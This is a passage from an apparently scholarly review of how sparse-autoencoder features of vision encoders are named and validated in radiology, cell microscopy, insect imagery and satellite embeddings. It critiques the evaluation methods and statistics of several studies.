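For each of these features, the team took the 20 strongest slices and picked the five least similar to one another. The multimodal model MedGemma 27B received these five slices with their metadata (modality, orientation, anatomy and patient demographics) and wrote a description. In a separate call, MedGemma received the same slices and ranked five descriptions by fit: the true one and four drawn at random from other features. Random guessing would rank the true description first 20% of the time, with a mean rank of 3.

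| Measure | BiomedParse | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| True description ranked first | 70 of 100 | 83 of 100 |
| Mean rank of true description | 1.48 | 1.26 |
| Monosemanticity score, range over 32 SAE settings | 0.036–0.394 | 0.356–0.714 |
| Share of embedding variance explained, same settings | 0.890–0.941 | 0.649–0.841 |
| AUROC for anatomical classification, full embedding | 0.907 | 0.912 |
| Share of that AUROC kept with ten features | 87.8% | 82.4% |

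Wesp and colleagues conclude from these results that a rich representation matters more for interpretability than training on images from the right field. But they compared only one model of each kind, and the two differ in architecture as well as training images. Chance alone would also produce a gap of 13 in 100 about one time in 25.

The team chose a sparser dictionary for DINOv3, with an average of 40 active features per slice at its largest size, compared with 160 for BiomedParse. This can't explain the whole difference in monosemanticity, because the two models' ranges barely overlap across the same 32 settings. But some of DINOv3's features may score well because they are active on few slices. The median feature at the finest level of its dictionary was active on about 152 slices, compared with about 1,200 for BiomedParse. An average scan has 493 slices, so the ten strongest slices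 for such a DINOv3 feature could be neighbours from a single scan, which would show the same organs whatever the feature responds to.

The scans also exclude disease, so the study shows only that a general encoder can separate scan types and normal anatomy about as well as a biomedical one. Recognising large organs with clear outlines may take less specialised training than recognising cell types. PathAI's researchers did not find features for cell types in an encoder trained on natural images.

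### Searching for slices by feature

Wesp and colleagues also used the features to search for images. For each of 1,000 test slices, they kept only the five most active features and retrieved the slices with the most similar activations. With BiomedParse, the retrieved slices had an average cosine similarity to the query of 0.954 in the full embedding space, compared with 0.976 when the search used the full embedding. With DINOv3, the figures were 0.831 and 0.895.

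BiomedParse's score looks better partly because its embeddings may all be fairly similar. A search using a single feature already reached 0.93. If two random slices had a similarity of 0.90, five features would recover about 70% of the possible improvement over a random choice, compared with the 97.7% that Wesp and colleagues get by dividing 0.954 by 0.976.

The descriptions also allowed text search. For the query "Axial CT of the abdomen and retroperitoneum in an elderly patient", a language model selected features with matching descriptions, and the system retrieved slices on which those features were active. DINOv3 had three features described as abdominal CT, and its search returned the right kind of slice. BiomedParse had no abdominal feature that distinguished CT from MRI, and its search returned chest images. This comparison used a single query. Wesp and colleagues say handling demographic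 details such as age remains an open problem.

### What the matching test can miss

Because MedGemma received the metadata, it could have written "axial CT of the chest" without looking at the slices. The judging step partly checks this, because the judge had to match descriptions to images without the metadata. But it doesn't show that the describing model could have recognised the pattern unaided. A researcher could test how much the images contributed by comparing the scores of descriptions written from the metadata alone with those of descriptions written from the images alone.

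MedGemma also judged its own descriptions. Wesp and colleagues used separate calls for describing and judging, and argue that the test therefore measures how well images and text match, not whether the model recognises its own writing. But a model that mistakes one structure for another will probably make the same mistake in both calls. Using a different model as the judge would help. So would using new slices, because the judge saw the same five that MedGemma had used to write the description.

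Random distractors make the test easier still. Suppose a judge can tell only the scan type and body region, and picks at random among the descriptions that fit. If each distractor has a probability $q$ of fitting as well as the true description, the judge picks the true one with probability

$$P = \frac{1-(1-q)^5}{5q}$$

With five body regions in both CT and MRI, all equally common, $q$ is 0.1 and $P$ is 0.82, which is almost exactly DINOv3's result. The descriptions may contain correct finer detail, but the matching test can't confirm it without distractors from the same modality and region.

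### Detecting a concept in new chest X-rays

A vague description does less well in the test that Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues used for chest X-rays in *MedSAE* (2025). Their encoder, MedCLIP, was trained with radiology reports, so they could have compared features with a concept bank. They used MedGemma instead because they found it difficult to build a robust medical vocabulary.

For each feature, the team gave the 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma the 15 strongest images and 15 from the middle of the activation range. They prompted it to ignore images that didn't fit and to be "precise and creative", so it could produce a plausible description even for a mixed set of images. The team then tested the description on 30 images drawn at random from all those that activated the feature and 30 that did not. MedGemma had to identify which ones showed the concept. A description that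 fits every chest X-ray would score 50%.

The team found 21 different descriptions of SAE features with an accuracy of at least 70%, compared with two for the individual numbers of the MedCLIP embedding. But the SAE has 8,192 features and the embedding only 512 numbers, so the same success rate would have given 32. The two counts are also hard to compare because the 21 exclude duplicate descriptions. The distributions of accuracy are better evidence because they don't depend on the number of features. High accuracy was more common among SAE features than among the embedding's numbers or SAE features with shuffled descriptions.

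Some of the 21 may still be due to luck. Someone guessing on 60 images would get at least 42 (70%) right about once in 750 attempts. About 5,700 of the SAE's features were ever active, so if the team tested all of them, about eight would reach 70% by chance. Chance is very unlikely to explain the 82% reached by the best description, which mentions severe pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs).

The descriptions also overlap. Nine of the 21 mention oedema, and two features are called "Pulmonary edema with cardiomegaly" and "Cardiomegaly with pulmonary edema" (cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart). Each name can pass the detection test, but a radiologist can't tell from the names how the two features differ.

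Renzulli and colleagues also measured how each feature's correlations were spread over the findings that CheXpert, the X-ray collection, labels. If $p_j$ is finding $j$'s share of the summed absolute correlations, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

The average entropy was 2.25 bits for SAE features and 2.38 bits for the original numbers. An even spread over $n$ findings has an entropy of $\log_2 n$, so these values correspond to even spreads over about 4.8 and 5.2 findings. By this measure, the SAE features were only slightly more specific than the original numbers.

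Success rates depend heavily on which features a study tests. Bouzid and colleagues ran a detection test on 99.5% of MAIRA-2's 16,384 features, using text alone. Only 1.8% had an F1 score above 0.75, and 46% scored below 0.5, which they give as the score for guessing. Most descriptions were too broad, matching many of the active cases but also inactive ones. These features come from the language part of MAIRA-2, so the percentages don't carry over to vision encoders, but they suggest that the 83% for DINOv3's top 100 features would fall if Wesp and colleagues tested the whole dictionary.

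### Pointing to a body part first

Describing a feature takes less guesswork when the multimodal model is given the places in the image where the feature is active. In *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images*, Pahuja, Stevens and colleagues (2026) used these locations to describe the body parts of insects and spiders. They trained an SAE on patch embeddings from DINOv2, so they could locate each feature in the image, as in the blood-cell study.

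The team selected features that could help distinguish a species from its close relatives. They calculated each feature's share of all strong activations in the species and in its whole genus. A feature with 2% of the activations in a species and 1% in its genus would qualify, provided both shares exceeded a minimum. A program then drew red boxes around the active regions in three images of the species, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general multimodal model, described what the boxed parts had in common. The resulting dataset has about 80,000 trait descriptions for 19,000 images.

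Three raters scored random samples of 30 descriptions per method from 1 (wrong or invented body part) to 5 (right part, with every trait visible). With three images per prompt, the average score rose from 3.15 without boxes to 3.91 with them. The paper calls the raters domain experts, but according to its appendix they were all authors.

Part of the gain may come from the format of the answers. Without boxes, Qwen listed the shape, colour and texture of the head, thorax, abdomen and legs, while with boxes it often described a single part. A longer list is more likely to contain a mistake, and raters could also have recognised the method they were scoring from the length of the answer.

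The boxes helped little unless the describing model was good enough. In a comparison with a stricter feature filter, they raised the 72-billion-parameter Qwen's rating from 3.15 to 3.58, but the 7-billion-parameter version's only from 2.85 to 2.90. GPT-5 mini did best, at 4.04. However, in one example where the boxes contained only background, GPT-5 mini and the smaller Qwen described body parts, and only the larger Qwen answered that there were no shared traits.

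A description can get a high rating without explaining the feature. The rubric's example of a perfect answer is "Leg: Thin, elongated, light brown, segmented", and the system gave this description to spiders from two genera, *Thymoites guanicae* and *Agyneta straminicola*. It may well be accurate for both. But the team chose these features because they were more common in one species than in its genus, and the description doesn't mention anything that would set the species apart.

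Pahuja and colleagues also fine-tuned BioCLIP, an image-text model for biology, on the dataset. Its accuracy at naming species in field photographs rose from 34.8% to 39.9%. Fine-tuning on the species names alone raised it to 39.6%, so the trait descriptions added only 0.3 points.

### Descriptions that are true of the images but wrong for the feature

Suppose an SAE feature responds to chest tubes, which doctors often insert to drain fluid from around the lungs (a pleural effusion). Suppose also that 80% of the X-rays that activate the feature show an effusion, compared with 20% of the others. A model given the strongest images may describe the feature as "pleural effusion". The table shows how this wrong description would score in each kind of test if the judge recognises effusions perfectly.

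| Test | Result for "pleural effusion" |
|---|---|
| Choose among five descriptions of the strongest images | Probably ranked first, unless a distractor mentions tubes or effusions |
| Rate the description against an image | High whenever the image shows an effusion |
| Separate active from random inactive images | 80% correct |
| Separate active images from inactive ones that all show an effusion | 40% correct |

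The wrong description would score 80%, higher than all but one of the 21 descriptions in *MedSAE*. Only the last test shows that it is wrong, because the images that don't activate the feature in that test match the description but lack the tube.

Such mistakes also occur with everyday photographs. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) found features that responded to a background, such as branches, but were described as the animal in front of it. They examined the 300 features for which two description methods disagreed most. For the encoder of InternVL3, a multimodal model, descriptions written from the strongest images named an animal instead of the background for 125 of the 300 features when a heatmap marked the active region, but for only 19 when the team hid everything outside that region. Because the 300 features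 were selected for extreme disagreement, these numbers don't give the error rate for ordinary features. They suggest, though, that Pahuja and colleagues might get more specific descriptions by hiding the rest of the insect instead of drawing a box.

The other method in that study uses no example images. Ferrando and colleagues fed the encoder a blank white image, added the feature's direction to its internal embeddings, and asked the attached language model to describe the image. None of the resulting descriptions named an animal when the feature represented a background. But the method requires an encoder that is already connected to a language model, and UNI2-h and Virchow2 are not.

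Hiding the rest of the image can also remove something the feature needs. A vision transformer mixes information between patches, so a feature may be active at one patch because of something elsewhere in the image. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, traced activations back to the patches that caused them. One CLIP feature that seemed to respond to an open mouth also needed the eyes and nose. They tested their method by inserting patches into images and measuring whether the feature became active.

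Another way to test a description is to generate new pictures from it and compare the feature's activation on them with its activation on random photographs, as Ferrando and colleagues did. For the encoder of Gemma 3, another multimodal model, the AUROC was 0.791 for descriptions from the strongest images with heatmaps, 0.675 for those from the blank image, and 0.838 for the two methods combined. Using this test on CT scans would require a generator that draws anatomy correctly from text.

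*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) used real photographs instead of a generator. A language model read captions of image patches, wrote a description of the feature, and then used that description to predict the activation of each patch in held-out images. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across 27 combinations of encoder, SAE and dataset. In a small user study, the model's scores correlated with people's at 0.62, with a wide 95% interval of 0.13 to 0.87.

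A standard monosemanticity score did not track these correlations. Wesp and colleagues used a different, organ-based score, but the result is a reason to check whether the descriptions of their 100 selected features predict activation. Their metadata would make a strict test fairly easy. For each feature, a researcher could collect new slices with the same modality, orientation and organs, half of them with the feature active, and ask a different model to identify the active half using only the description. If the model did no better than guessing, the description would add nothing useful to the metadata.

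## Can experimental records replace words for cells and tissue?

Biologists seldom write captions for Cell Painting images, so image-text models and multimodal language models have had little chance to learn words for what the images show. But laboratories do record what they did to the cells in each well, one of the small compartments of a plate. The record gives the gene that CRISPR knocked out or the compound added, or notes that the cells were untreated. A researcher can label a feature with the recorded condition that best predicts when the feature is active. This requires no text encoder, and the researcher can test the label on every image instead of only the few that activate the feature most strongly.

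### Building a dictionary without a trained encoder

Donhauser and colleagues tried this with their masked autoencoders for microscopy. They averaged the patch embeddings of each crop into one embedding and rebuilt it from a dictionary of 8,192 directions. Their method, iterative codebook feature learning (ICFL), has no trained encoder to choose the active features. It searches for them in rounds:

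1. Take the dot product of every direction with the embedding, and select the five directions with the highest values.
2. Calculate the activations for these five that rebuild the embedding with the smallest squared error.
3. Subtract the rebuilt part, and start again with the remainder.

After 20 rounds, at most 100 features are active. Training then holds these activations fixed and adjusts the directions and an offset to reduce the same reconstruction loss as in a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

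The subtraction keeps similar directions from crowding out others. Suppose a dictionary has the directions $a = (1, 0, 0)$, $b' = (0.8, 0.6, 0)$ and $c = (0, 0, 1)$, and the embedding is (1, 0, 0.5). The dot products are 1, 0.8 and 0.5. Picking the two highest at once gives $a$ and $b'$, and misses $c$. Picking one per round gives $a$ first, and subtracting it leaves (0, 0, 0.5). The dot products with $b'$ and $c$ are now 0 and 0.5, so the second round picks $c$, which completes the reconstruction of the embedding. The encoder of a TopK SAE can learn to avoid some of these mistakes, but it has to select all its directions in a single step.

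ICFL also leaves few directions unused. In a TopK SAE, a direction improves only when the encoder selects it, so one that scores low from the start may never change. In ICFL, a direction comes into use as soon as it matches what remains of some embedding. Every 100 training steps, ICFL also finds pairs of directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9 and replaces one of each pair with a random direction.

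### Whitening on untreated cells

Cells differ even when nobody has treated them, for example because they are at different stages of division. This variation occurs in every experiment and can be much larger than the effect of a knockout. Training on squared error would therefore spend much of the dictionary on it. To prevent this, Donhauser and colleagues first rescaled every embedding using untreated cells from the lining of blood vessels:

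$$\tilde{x} = \Lambda^{-1/2}\, V^{\top} (x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average embedding of the untreated cells. The columns of $V$ are their principal components, the directions along which they vary independently, and $\Lambda$ holds the variance along each. After this step, called whitening, the untreated cells vary equally in all directions.

Suppose untreated cells vary with a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 0.5 along another, and a knockout shifts cells by 2 along the second. Leaving the normal variation along the first direction out of the dictionary adds about 100 to the squared error per image, while leaving out the knockout adds 4. Whitening divides values along the first direction by 10 and along the second by 0.5, which changes these errors to 1 and 16. A feature for the knockout then reduces the error more than one for the normal variation.

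Donhauser and colleagues call this weak supervision. Training uses one recorded fact, whether a well was untreated, and never receives gene names or descriptions of what losing a gene does. That fact still steers the dictionary towards the effects of treatments, so the features don't come from the images alone. Whitening can also amplify noise, because the directions it stretches most are those in which untreated cells vary least, whether or not any treatment has an effect there.

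### Is the comparison with TopK fair?

Donhauser and colleagues counted a feature as unused if it was active on fewer than one in 100,000 crops during the last 1,000 training steps. The table gives the number of unused features out of 8,192.

| Method | Without whitening | With whitening |
|---|---|---|
| ICFL | 55 | 341 |
| TopK SAE | 7,640 | 8,026 |

With whitening, the TopK SAE regularly used only 166 features but had to activate 100 on every crop. On average, each of those features was therefore active on about 60% of crops, compared with about 1.3% for ICFL features. The TopK dictionary was hardly sparse and behaved more like an ordinary compression of the embedding to 166 numbers.

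Linear classifiers trained on the rebuilt embeddings did about equally well with TopK and ICFL, since 166 well-chosen numbers can hold most of what such a classifier needs. But ICFL's features matched the experimental labels much more closely than TopK's, because a feature active on 60% of all images can't single out one treatment very well.

A better TopK baseline might close much of this gap. One known remedy for unused features is a second loss that trains them to reconstruct what the active features missed. Donhauser and colleagues describe this remedy, but the loss they give for TopK contains only the ordinary reconstruction error. In *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models*, Vilars, Trinh and colleagues (2026) used it with a variant of TopK on eleven encoders and report very few unused features. Their embeddings came from tissue and had not been whitened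 on controls, so the remedy might work less well on microscopy embeddings. Donhauser and colleagues varied the learning rate and found TopK unstable when combined with whitening. Their results show that ICFL was much easier to train on these data, but are weak evidence that it would beat a TopK SAE with most of its features in use.

### How closely do features follow the records?

Donhauser and colleagues compared features with experimental records using two selectivity scores. Average selectivity is the share of images with a label on which the feature is active, minus the share among all other images. Maximum selectivity instead subtracts the share for the closest rival label. If a feature is active on 40% of the images with one knockout, 10% of all others and 35% of those with the closest rival, its average selectivity is 0.30 and its maximum selectivity is 0.05. The feature responds to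 something about the first knockout, but it is active almost as often on images with the rival knockout.

A label can also be nearly always wrong even when the average selectivity is fairly high. If the label in this example is one of 1,138 equally common treatments, only about one in 285 of the images on which the feature is active has that label, and the rest come from the other 1,137 treatments.

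The table shows the number of ICFL features whose average selectivity exceeds each threshold for at least one label, and the accuracy, averaged over the labels, of a linear classifier that uses the full embedding. Small interfering RNAs (siRNAs) reduce a gene's activity by destroying its messenger RNA, whereas CRISPR cuts the gene itself. The gene groups combine CRISPR knockouts of genes that work together.

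| Records | Labels | Classifier accuracy | Above 0.5 | Above 0.2 | Above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell type | 23 | 97.2% | 73 | 455 | 928 |
| siRNA | 1,138 | 51.6% | 0 | 141 | 681 |
| Single CRISPR knockouts | 5 | 94.6% | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| Gene groups | 39 | 32.1% | 0 | 37 | 166 |

Cell types have the best results, with about 20 features above 0.2 per type. siRNAs have roughly one such feature per eight labels. Another 77 features exceeded 0.2 for an experimental batch, which is not a biological label.

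Features can pass the lowest threshold too easily by chance for siRNAs. Each siRNA has only about 71 images, so the share of active images varies considerably. A feature that is active on a random 10% of images would exceed 0.1 for four or five of the 1,138 siRNAs. Only about one in a thousand such features would exceed 0.2 for any siRNA, so the 141 are much better evidence than the 681.

The five CRISPR knockouts were chosen because they change cells strongly and consistently. A linear classifier identifies them almost perfectly from the embedding, yet only two features exceed 0.2. The information is spread over many features, so a search for one feature per knockout finds little of it.

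An siRNA label can also give the wrong gene. An siRNA often silences other genes besides its target, and does so consistently. A feature that correlates with the siRNA may therefore be responding to the loss of a gene that isn't in the record.

### A comparison with measurements that have names

CellProfiler, a standard program for microscopy, outlines each cell and measures properties such as the size of its nucleus. Donhauser and colleagues compared their ICFL features with 964 of these hand-designed measurements. They counted a measurement as active when its value was unusually high or low, with the cut-off set so that about 100 were active per image, as in ICFL. For each siRNA in a subset of the data, they took the best average selectivity in each set. ICFL nearly matched CellProfiler, but the limit of 100 somewhat lowered CellProfiler's score, which was highest with about 300 active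 measurements.

Across siRNAs, the best scores of the two sets correlated at 0.71. Donhauser and colleagues suggest that the features capture similar patterns, but the scores could correlate even if they don't. Some siRNAs change cells drastically and others hardly at all, and any two reasonable methods will score higher on the drastic ones.

Correlating each ICFL feature with each of the 964 measurements would be a more direct test. It could also produce names that describe appearance, such as "small nucleus", which records of treatments can't supply.

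Treis, Moshkov and colleagues (2026) did something close to this with whole embeddings in *Same Encoder, Different Winner*. They fine-tuned three encoders on Cell Painting images and used linear regression to predict more than 1,300 CellProfiler measurements from the embeddings. On a batch of images held out from training, the median correlation between predicted and actual values ranged from 0.18 to 0.55, depending on the encoder, the dataset and how they cropped the cells. Brightness and texture were easiest to predict, while shape was hard, so names taken from CellProfiler would probably cover some kinds of feature much better than others.

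### The adherens junctions feature

One ICFL feature correlated strongly with knockouts of genes for adherens junctions, the protein structures that hold neighbouring cells together. Its best-matching images mostly show small, bright, separate cells, as one would expect when cells can't attach to each other.

CRISPR fails in some cells, so a well labelled as a knockout also contains cells that look untreated. Donhauser and colleagues used this mix of cells to test where in the image the feature responds. They computed the cosine similarity between the feature's direction and each patch embedding and drew the results as a heatmap. Judging by appearance, an expert had classed 93 of the 124 cells in five images as affected and 31 as control-like. The heatmap was bright over all 93 affected cells and dark over 27 of the 31 control-like cells.

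That makes 120 of 124 cells correct, compared with 93 from labeling every cell as affected. The agreement is impressive because the record applied to whole wells, so the encoder and dictionary had no labels for individual cells. But the five images were among the eight that matched the feature best, and someone had to judge by eye whether each cell was dark or bright. The heatmap might separate the cells less cleanly on an average image from the same knockouts.

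The heatmap also makes the feature harder to name. Its bright areas form rings around the compact cells, and the empty background matches the feature about as well as the affected cells. Donhauser and colleagues interpret the rings as places where actin, part of the cell's internal skeleton, should be but is missing. They saw a similar pattern with PLK1, a gene that cells need to divide: the best-matching patches lay outside the cells. Features like these may respond mainly to empty space, which many knockouts can produce.

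### A gene name states a cause

The label "adherens junctions" names what the laboratory disabled. A reader can't infer from it that the cells are small and bright, or that much of the background is exposed. Occasionally the gene's function gives a good hint about how the cells look. OPA1 helps mitochondria keep their shape, and the feature that Donhauser and colleagues linked to its knockout responded where mitochondria were enlarged. The experimental record gave a reason to examine the mitochondria, but finding that they were enlarged required looking at the images.

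Cells can look the same for different reasons, and a single gene can produce several appearances. Results from CellCLIP, a CLIP-style model for Cell Painting, suggest that the latter is common. Lu, Weinberger and colleagues (2025) turned each experimental record into a sentence, such as "A cell painting image of U2OS cells treated with CRISPR, targeting genes: AP2S1." (U2OS is a line of bone cancer cells.) For compounds, the sentence contains the name and a text encoding of the chemical structure. They trained the model on these sentences paired with images from the same treatments.

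In a test on 2,115 compounds that were not in the training data, the model used the images to rank the right compound first 1.25% of the time and in the top ten 7.4% of the time. Guessing would give 0.05% and 0.5%. Part of the improvement over earlier models came from using text. With the same image encoder, replacing a network for chemical structures with a text encoder raised the top-ten figure from 2.6% to 6.0%. But none of the sentences describes what a cell looks like, so the closest phrase for a feature would still name a treatment.

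Lu and colleagues then compared images of different treatments that target the same gene. They measured mean average precision, which is 1 when all the related treatments rank first. It was 0.413 when both treatments were of the same kind, such as two compounds, but only 0.043 when the kinds differed, such as a compound and a CRISPR knockout. No other model in the comparison exceeded 0.032 on the mixed pairs. Judging by these models, blocking a gene's protein with a drug and knocking out the gene usually don't produce similar images, so the gene's name doesn't seem to determine what the cells look like.

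Adding more biology to the text hasn't solved this. A description of what a protein does in a healthy cell still leaves out how the cell looks without it. *MorphoCLIP* (Ilyosbekov, Gajjar and Jin, 2026) extended the sentences with descriptions of each gene and its function from UniProt, a public protein database. The model matched new images to the right description more often than chance, but it still matched compounds to genes unreliably. Counting different treatments that target the same gene as partial matches during training didn't consistently improve results.

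Even the model's success at finding descriptions may simply come from recognising which kind of plate an image came from. The 86 treatments in the test set are a mixture of compounds, CRISPR knockouts and genes made overactive, and each plate is closely tied to one kind of treatment. If the model can recognise the kind of plate, it has perhaps 20 to 40 candidates left, and its chance of a lucky top-ten hit rises from 12% to about 25–50%. Ranking each image only against treatments of its own kind would remove this advantage.

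### When counting cells is enough

Many treatments kill cells or stop them dividing, which leaves fewer cells in the well. Seal, Dee and colleagues (2026) showed in *Counting cells can accurately predict small-molecule bioactivity benchmarks* that the number of cells alone often does well on benchmarks for predicting which compounds are active in a biological test. Their preprint, *Small molecule bioactivity benchmarks are often well-predicted by counting cells*, gives two reasons. Many of the tests measure cell health directly. Others are meant to detect something more specific, but the compounds active in them also change the number of cells.

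Feature labels have the same weakness. A feature that responds to empty background will be active for every knockout that thins out the cells. Its average selectivity can be high for all of these knockouts, because most others leave the cell count unchanged. A researcher who labels the feature with the highest-scoring gene is naming a general effect after one gene. Maximum selectivity would reveal the problem, as would comparing the knockout only with images that contain the same number of cells.

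Not everything outside the cell is a distraction, though. Treis and colleagues prepared each cell image in several versions, including an ordinary crop and one in which everything outside the cell was black. They also gave some images corner patches whose brightness encoded the local number of cells. They then fine-tuned and tested each encoder on every version.

On RxRx3-core, a collection of CRISPR knockouts, the encoder SubCell matched repeats of the same treatment almost as well without the background as with it, with a mean average precision of 0.716 compared with 0.760. Adding the patches recovered 84% of this loss, so cell density accounts for most of it. Removing the background hurt performance much more when SubCell had to match images from a new batch to the same treatment in older batches. A correct match appeared in the top ten 31% of the time with the background and 10% without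 it, and adding the patches recovered only 8% of the loss.

In Treis and colleagues' own results, ordinary crops did better than isolated cells on a new batch for all three encoders on all three datasets. This fits poorly with their conclusion that background signal is specific to a batch and doesn't transfer, because removing such a signal should matter less in a new batch. Something around the cell seems to carry over between batches, and it isn't just the local cell count. It could be the way neighbouring cells touch or keep apart, which a knockout of adherens junctions changes. Blackening the surroundings to isolate the cells may also have made the images harder for the encoders for reasons unrelated to biology.

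### Gene activity measured on the tissue itself

A knockout record applies to a whole well, including the cells in which the knockout failed. Records for tissue can now be more precise. Xenium, a laboratory instrument, locates individual RNA molecules on a tissue section that can also be stained and photographed, so researchers can tell which genes are active in the area each image tile shows. Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues used gene activity to check two PICASSO features that pathologists had already named. Vilars and colleagues instead start with the genes and look for corresponding features.

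Their benchmark, BioScore, covers 52 cell identities, each defined by marker genes. Plasma cells, for example, are tiles where MZB1, JCHAIN and SDC1 are all unusually active. The team trained an SAE for each encoder without any gene data and sorted its features into 3,000 groups with similar directions, so that encoders with larger dictionaries would not have more chances to match. They then compared the groups with the identities on 112,056 tiles from 27 tissue sections. Each identity receives the group $g$ with the highest quality

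$$Q(g, s) = \rho(g, s) - 3\,U(g, s)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the group's activation and the activity of the marker genes for identity $s$. The impurity $U$ lowers the score of a group that also follows other identities. Some overlap is unavoidable, because certain cells tend to occur together. If plasma cells and B cells correlate at 0.5, and a group follows plasma cells at 0.6, it should follow B cells at about 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 even if it responds only to plasma cells. If the actual correlation with B cells is 0.4, the excess is 0.1. With no other identities to consider, $U$ is 0.1 and the quality is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3.

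Without the impurity penalty, one group often served for several kinds of cell, so the 52 identities shared only 34 to 43 groups. Adding the penalty raised the number of different groups to between 46 and 51. The penalty therefore serves the same purpose in BioScore as maximum selectivity does for knockouts.

Each encoder's score is an average over the identities, with each broad class of cells counting equally. The eight pathology encoders scored between 0.299 and 0.371, while three encoders trained on everyday images scored between 0.214 and 0.232. Training the SAEs from five different seeds changed the scores by far less than the gap between the two kinds of encoder. The six best pathology models were within 0.017 of one another, too close for their ranking to mean much.

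PathAI's researchers found none of their cell-type features in an encoder trained on natural images. Vilars and colleagues found that such encoders track some cell identities about as well as pathology models do, including fat cells and ovarian cancer cells. But for hormone-producing cells in the pancreas, the average correlation was 0.57 for pathology models and 0.09 for natural-image encoders. Because BioScore picks the best of 3,000 groups, part of every score may come from the search itself. Running it on a dictionary of random directions would show how much.

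Vilars and colleagues also trained a linear regression to predict each identity's gene activity directly from the embeddings. The encoders ranked similarly, but the correlations were higher, averaging 0.33 to 0.54 compared with 0.21 to 0.37 for the feature groups. As with the five CRISPR knockouts, the embedding contains more information about a label than any single feature or group does.

No encoder had a useful group for mast cells or for one type of natural killer cell. Even among pathology models, average correlations were at most 0.04. Vilars and colleagues suspect that many immune cells are too small and scattered to influence the embedding of a tile 120 micrometres wide. BioScore couldn't test fibroblasts or liver cells, although both are common and easy for a pathologist to recognise, because none of the gene panels measured their main markers.

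The 52 identities give names to at most 51 of the 3,000 groups in each dictionary. These names are closer to what a pathologist would write than the name of a knocked-out gene is, because "plasma cell" refers to something visible on the slide. But they don't establish what the encoder responds to. The pancreatic cells sit together in small islands, and a group that tracks them could respond to the cells or to the outline of the island. A pathologist could find out which by looking for tiles where only one is present, such as tiles with single hormone-producing cells outside an island.

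## Can existing maps label the features of satellite encoders?

Agencies, companies and volunteers have already mapped most of the Earth's surface for land cover, roads, soils and landforms, whereas biologists have to measure gene activity anew for each tissue section. To name a feature of a satellite encoder, a researcher can look up what the maps show where the feature is active. This works even for encoders whose input doesn't look like a photograph.

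### Two encoders that describe single pixels

AlphaEarth and Tessera produce pixel embeddings, one list of numbers per year for each 10-metre square of land. Users can download these lists without running the encoders. Tessera computes each pixel's list from that pixel's history alone. AlphaEarth treats the images of a place as a video and combines information across space and time, so a pixel's 64 numbers also depend on its surroundings.

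AlphaEarth also had more varied training data. *AlphaEarth Foundations* (Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues, 2025) describes an embedding that has to hold enough information to reconstruct optical and radar images, laser height measurements, elevation, climate records and a land-cover map. A separate text model aligns the embedding with geotagged Wikipedia articles and species records from the Global Biodiversity Information Facility. Users can't name features with this alignment, however, because the released materials that Brown and colleagues list include the embeddings, test datasets and training locations, but no text encoder to place a phrase in the embedding space.

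Comparing the two encoders is therefore not a controlled test of text alignment. If AlphaEarth's features were easier to name, the reason could be the text, the land-cover map, the climate records or the neighbouring pixels. Brown and colleagues ran an experiment that added data sources step by step, but it can't isolate the effect of the text because they added the Wikipedia articles and the land-cover map together.

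### From a pixel to a map class

A language model can describe a CT slice or an X-ray, but it has very little to describe in a satellite pixel, which is one dot in a Sentinel-2 image. An aerial photograph of the area would show more, but most of the land in it would not have been used to compute Tessera's embedding.

Benson and colleagues therefore used maps. They sampled 210,000 patches of land worldwide, each 640 metres wide. They trained SAEs on the embeddings from about half of the patches and compared the features with 14 categorical maps on the other half. A categorical map gives each place one class, such as "tree cover" or "cropland". The finest maps show roads, water, land use and infrastructure at a resolution of about one metre, and the coarsest is a land-cover grid with 500-metre cells.

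These maps are imperfect labels for 10-metre pixels. A 500-metre map cell assigns one class to 2,500 pixels, even if it contains fields, a road and a farmhouse. Some maps describe 2018 or 2021, while the embeddings describe 2024. Others come from the same Sentinel satellites as the embeddings, so a match may mean only that two models interpret the images the same way.

Benson and colleagues sorted the maps' classes into 20 concept groups because the maps overlap and partly contradict each other. "Forest", for example, collects tree classes from nine maps, and "soil" contains 30 soil types. For each feature and class, they drew up to 2,500 pixels of the class and an equal number of other pixels, then calculated the AUROC for telling the two sets apart by the feature's activation. They replaced an AUROC $A$ below 0.5 with $1 - A$, so that a feature can also mark a class by staying inactive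 on it. A feature matches a group if its AUROC reaches 0.65 for at least one class in the group. The count includes only features with an AUROC above 0.51 for at least one class, which they call live.

Most of the 88% of live AlphaEarth features that match at most one group match none, which makes that figure less impressive. Of the 672 live features in the main SAE, 80% matched no group and only 8% matched exactly one, while a typical number in the original embedding matched 12 groups. Of the 136 features that matched any group, about 60% matched more than one. Some of these multiple matches are legitimate, since peat soils and wetlands, for example, occur in the same places.

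The original numbers were also better detectors. The most specific feature for each of 13 groups detected that group with an average AUROC of 0.75, while the original numbers picked by the same rule averaged 0.84.

### Why a random dictionary scores as well

Benson and colleagues measured how much of this result comes from learning the dictionary by running a control with random, fixed directions. In the control, only the encoder learns, and it chooses which directions to use for each pixel and how strongly.

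The table compares this control with two SAEs trained on AlphaEarth, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. All three have 1,024 entries, of which about 16 are active per pixel. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of pixels, so the number per pixel can vary. The control uses the same rule. Matryoshka, the main SAE in the previous figures, is also trained to reconstruct the embedding from only the first fifth of its dictionary.

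| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK | Random frozen dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live features | 672 | 973 | 974 |
| Live features that match at most one group | 88% | 94% | 89% |
| Map classes (of 159) that some feature tracks with an AUROC of at least 0.60 | 146 | 140 | 129 |
| Variance left unexplained | 3.0% | 2.7% | 22% |

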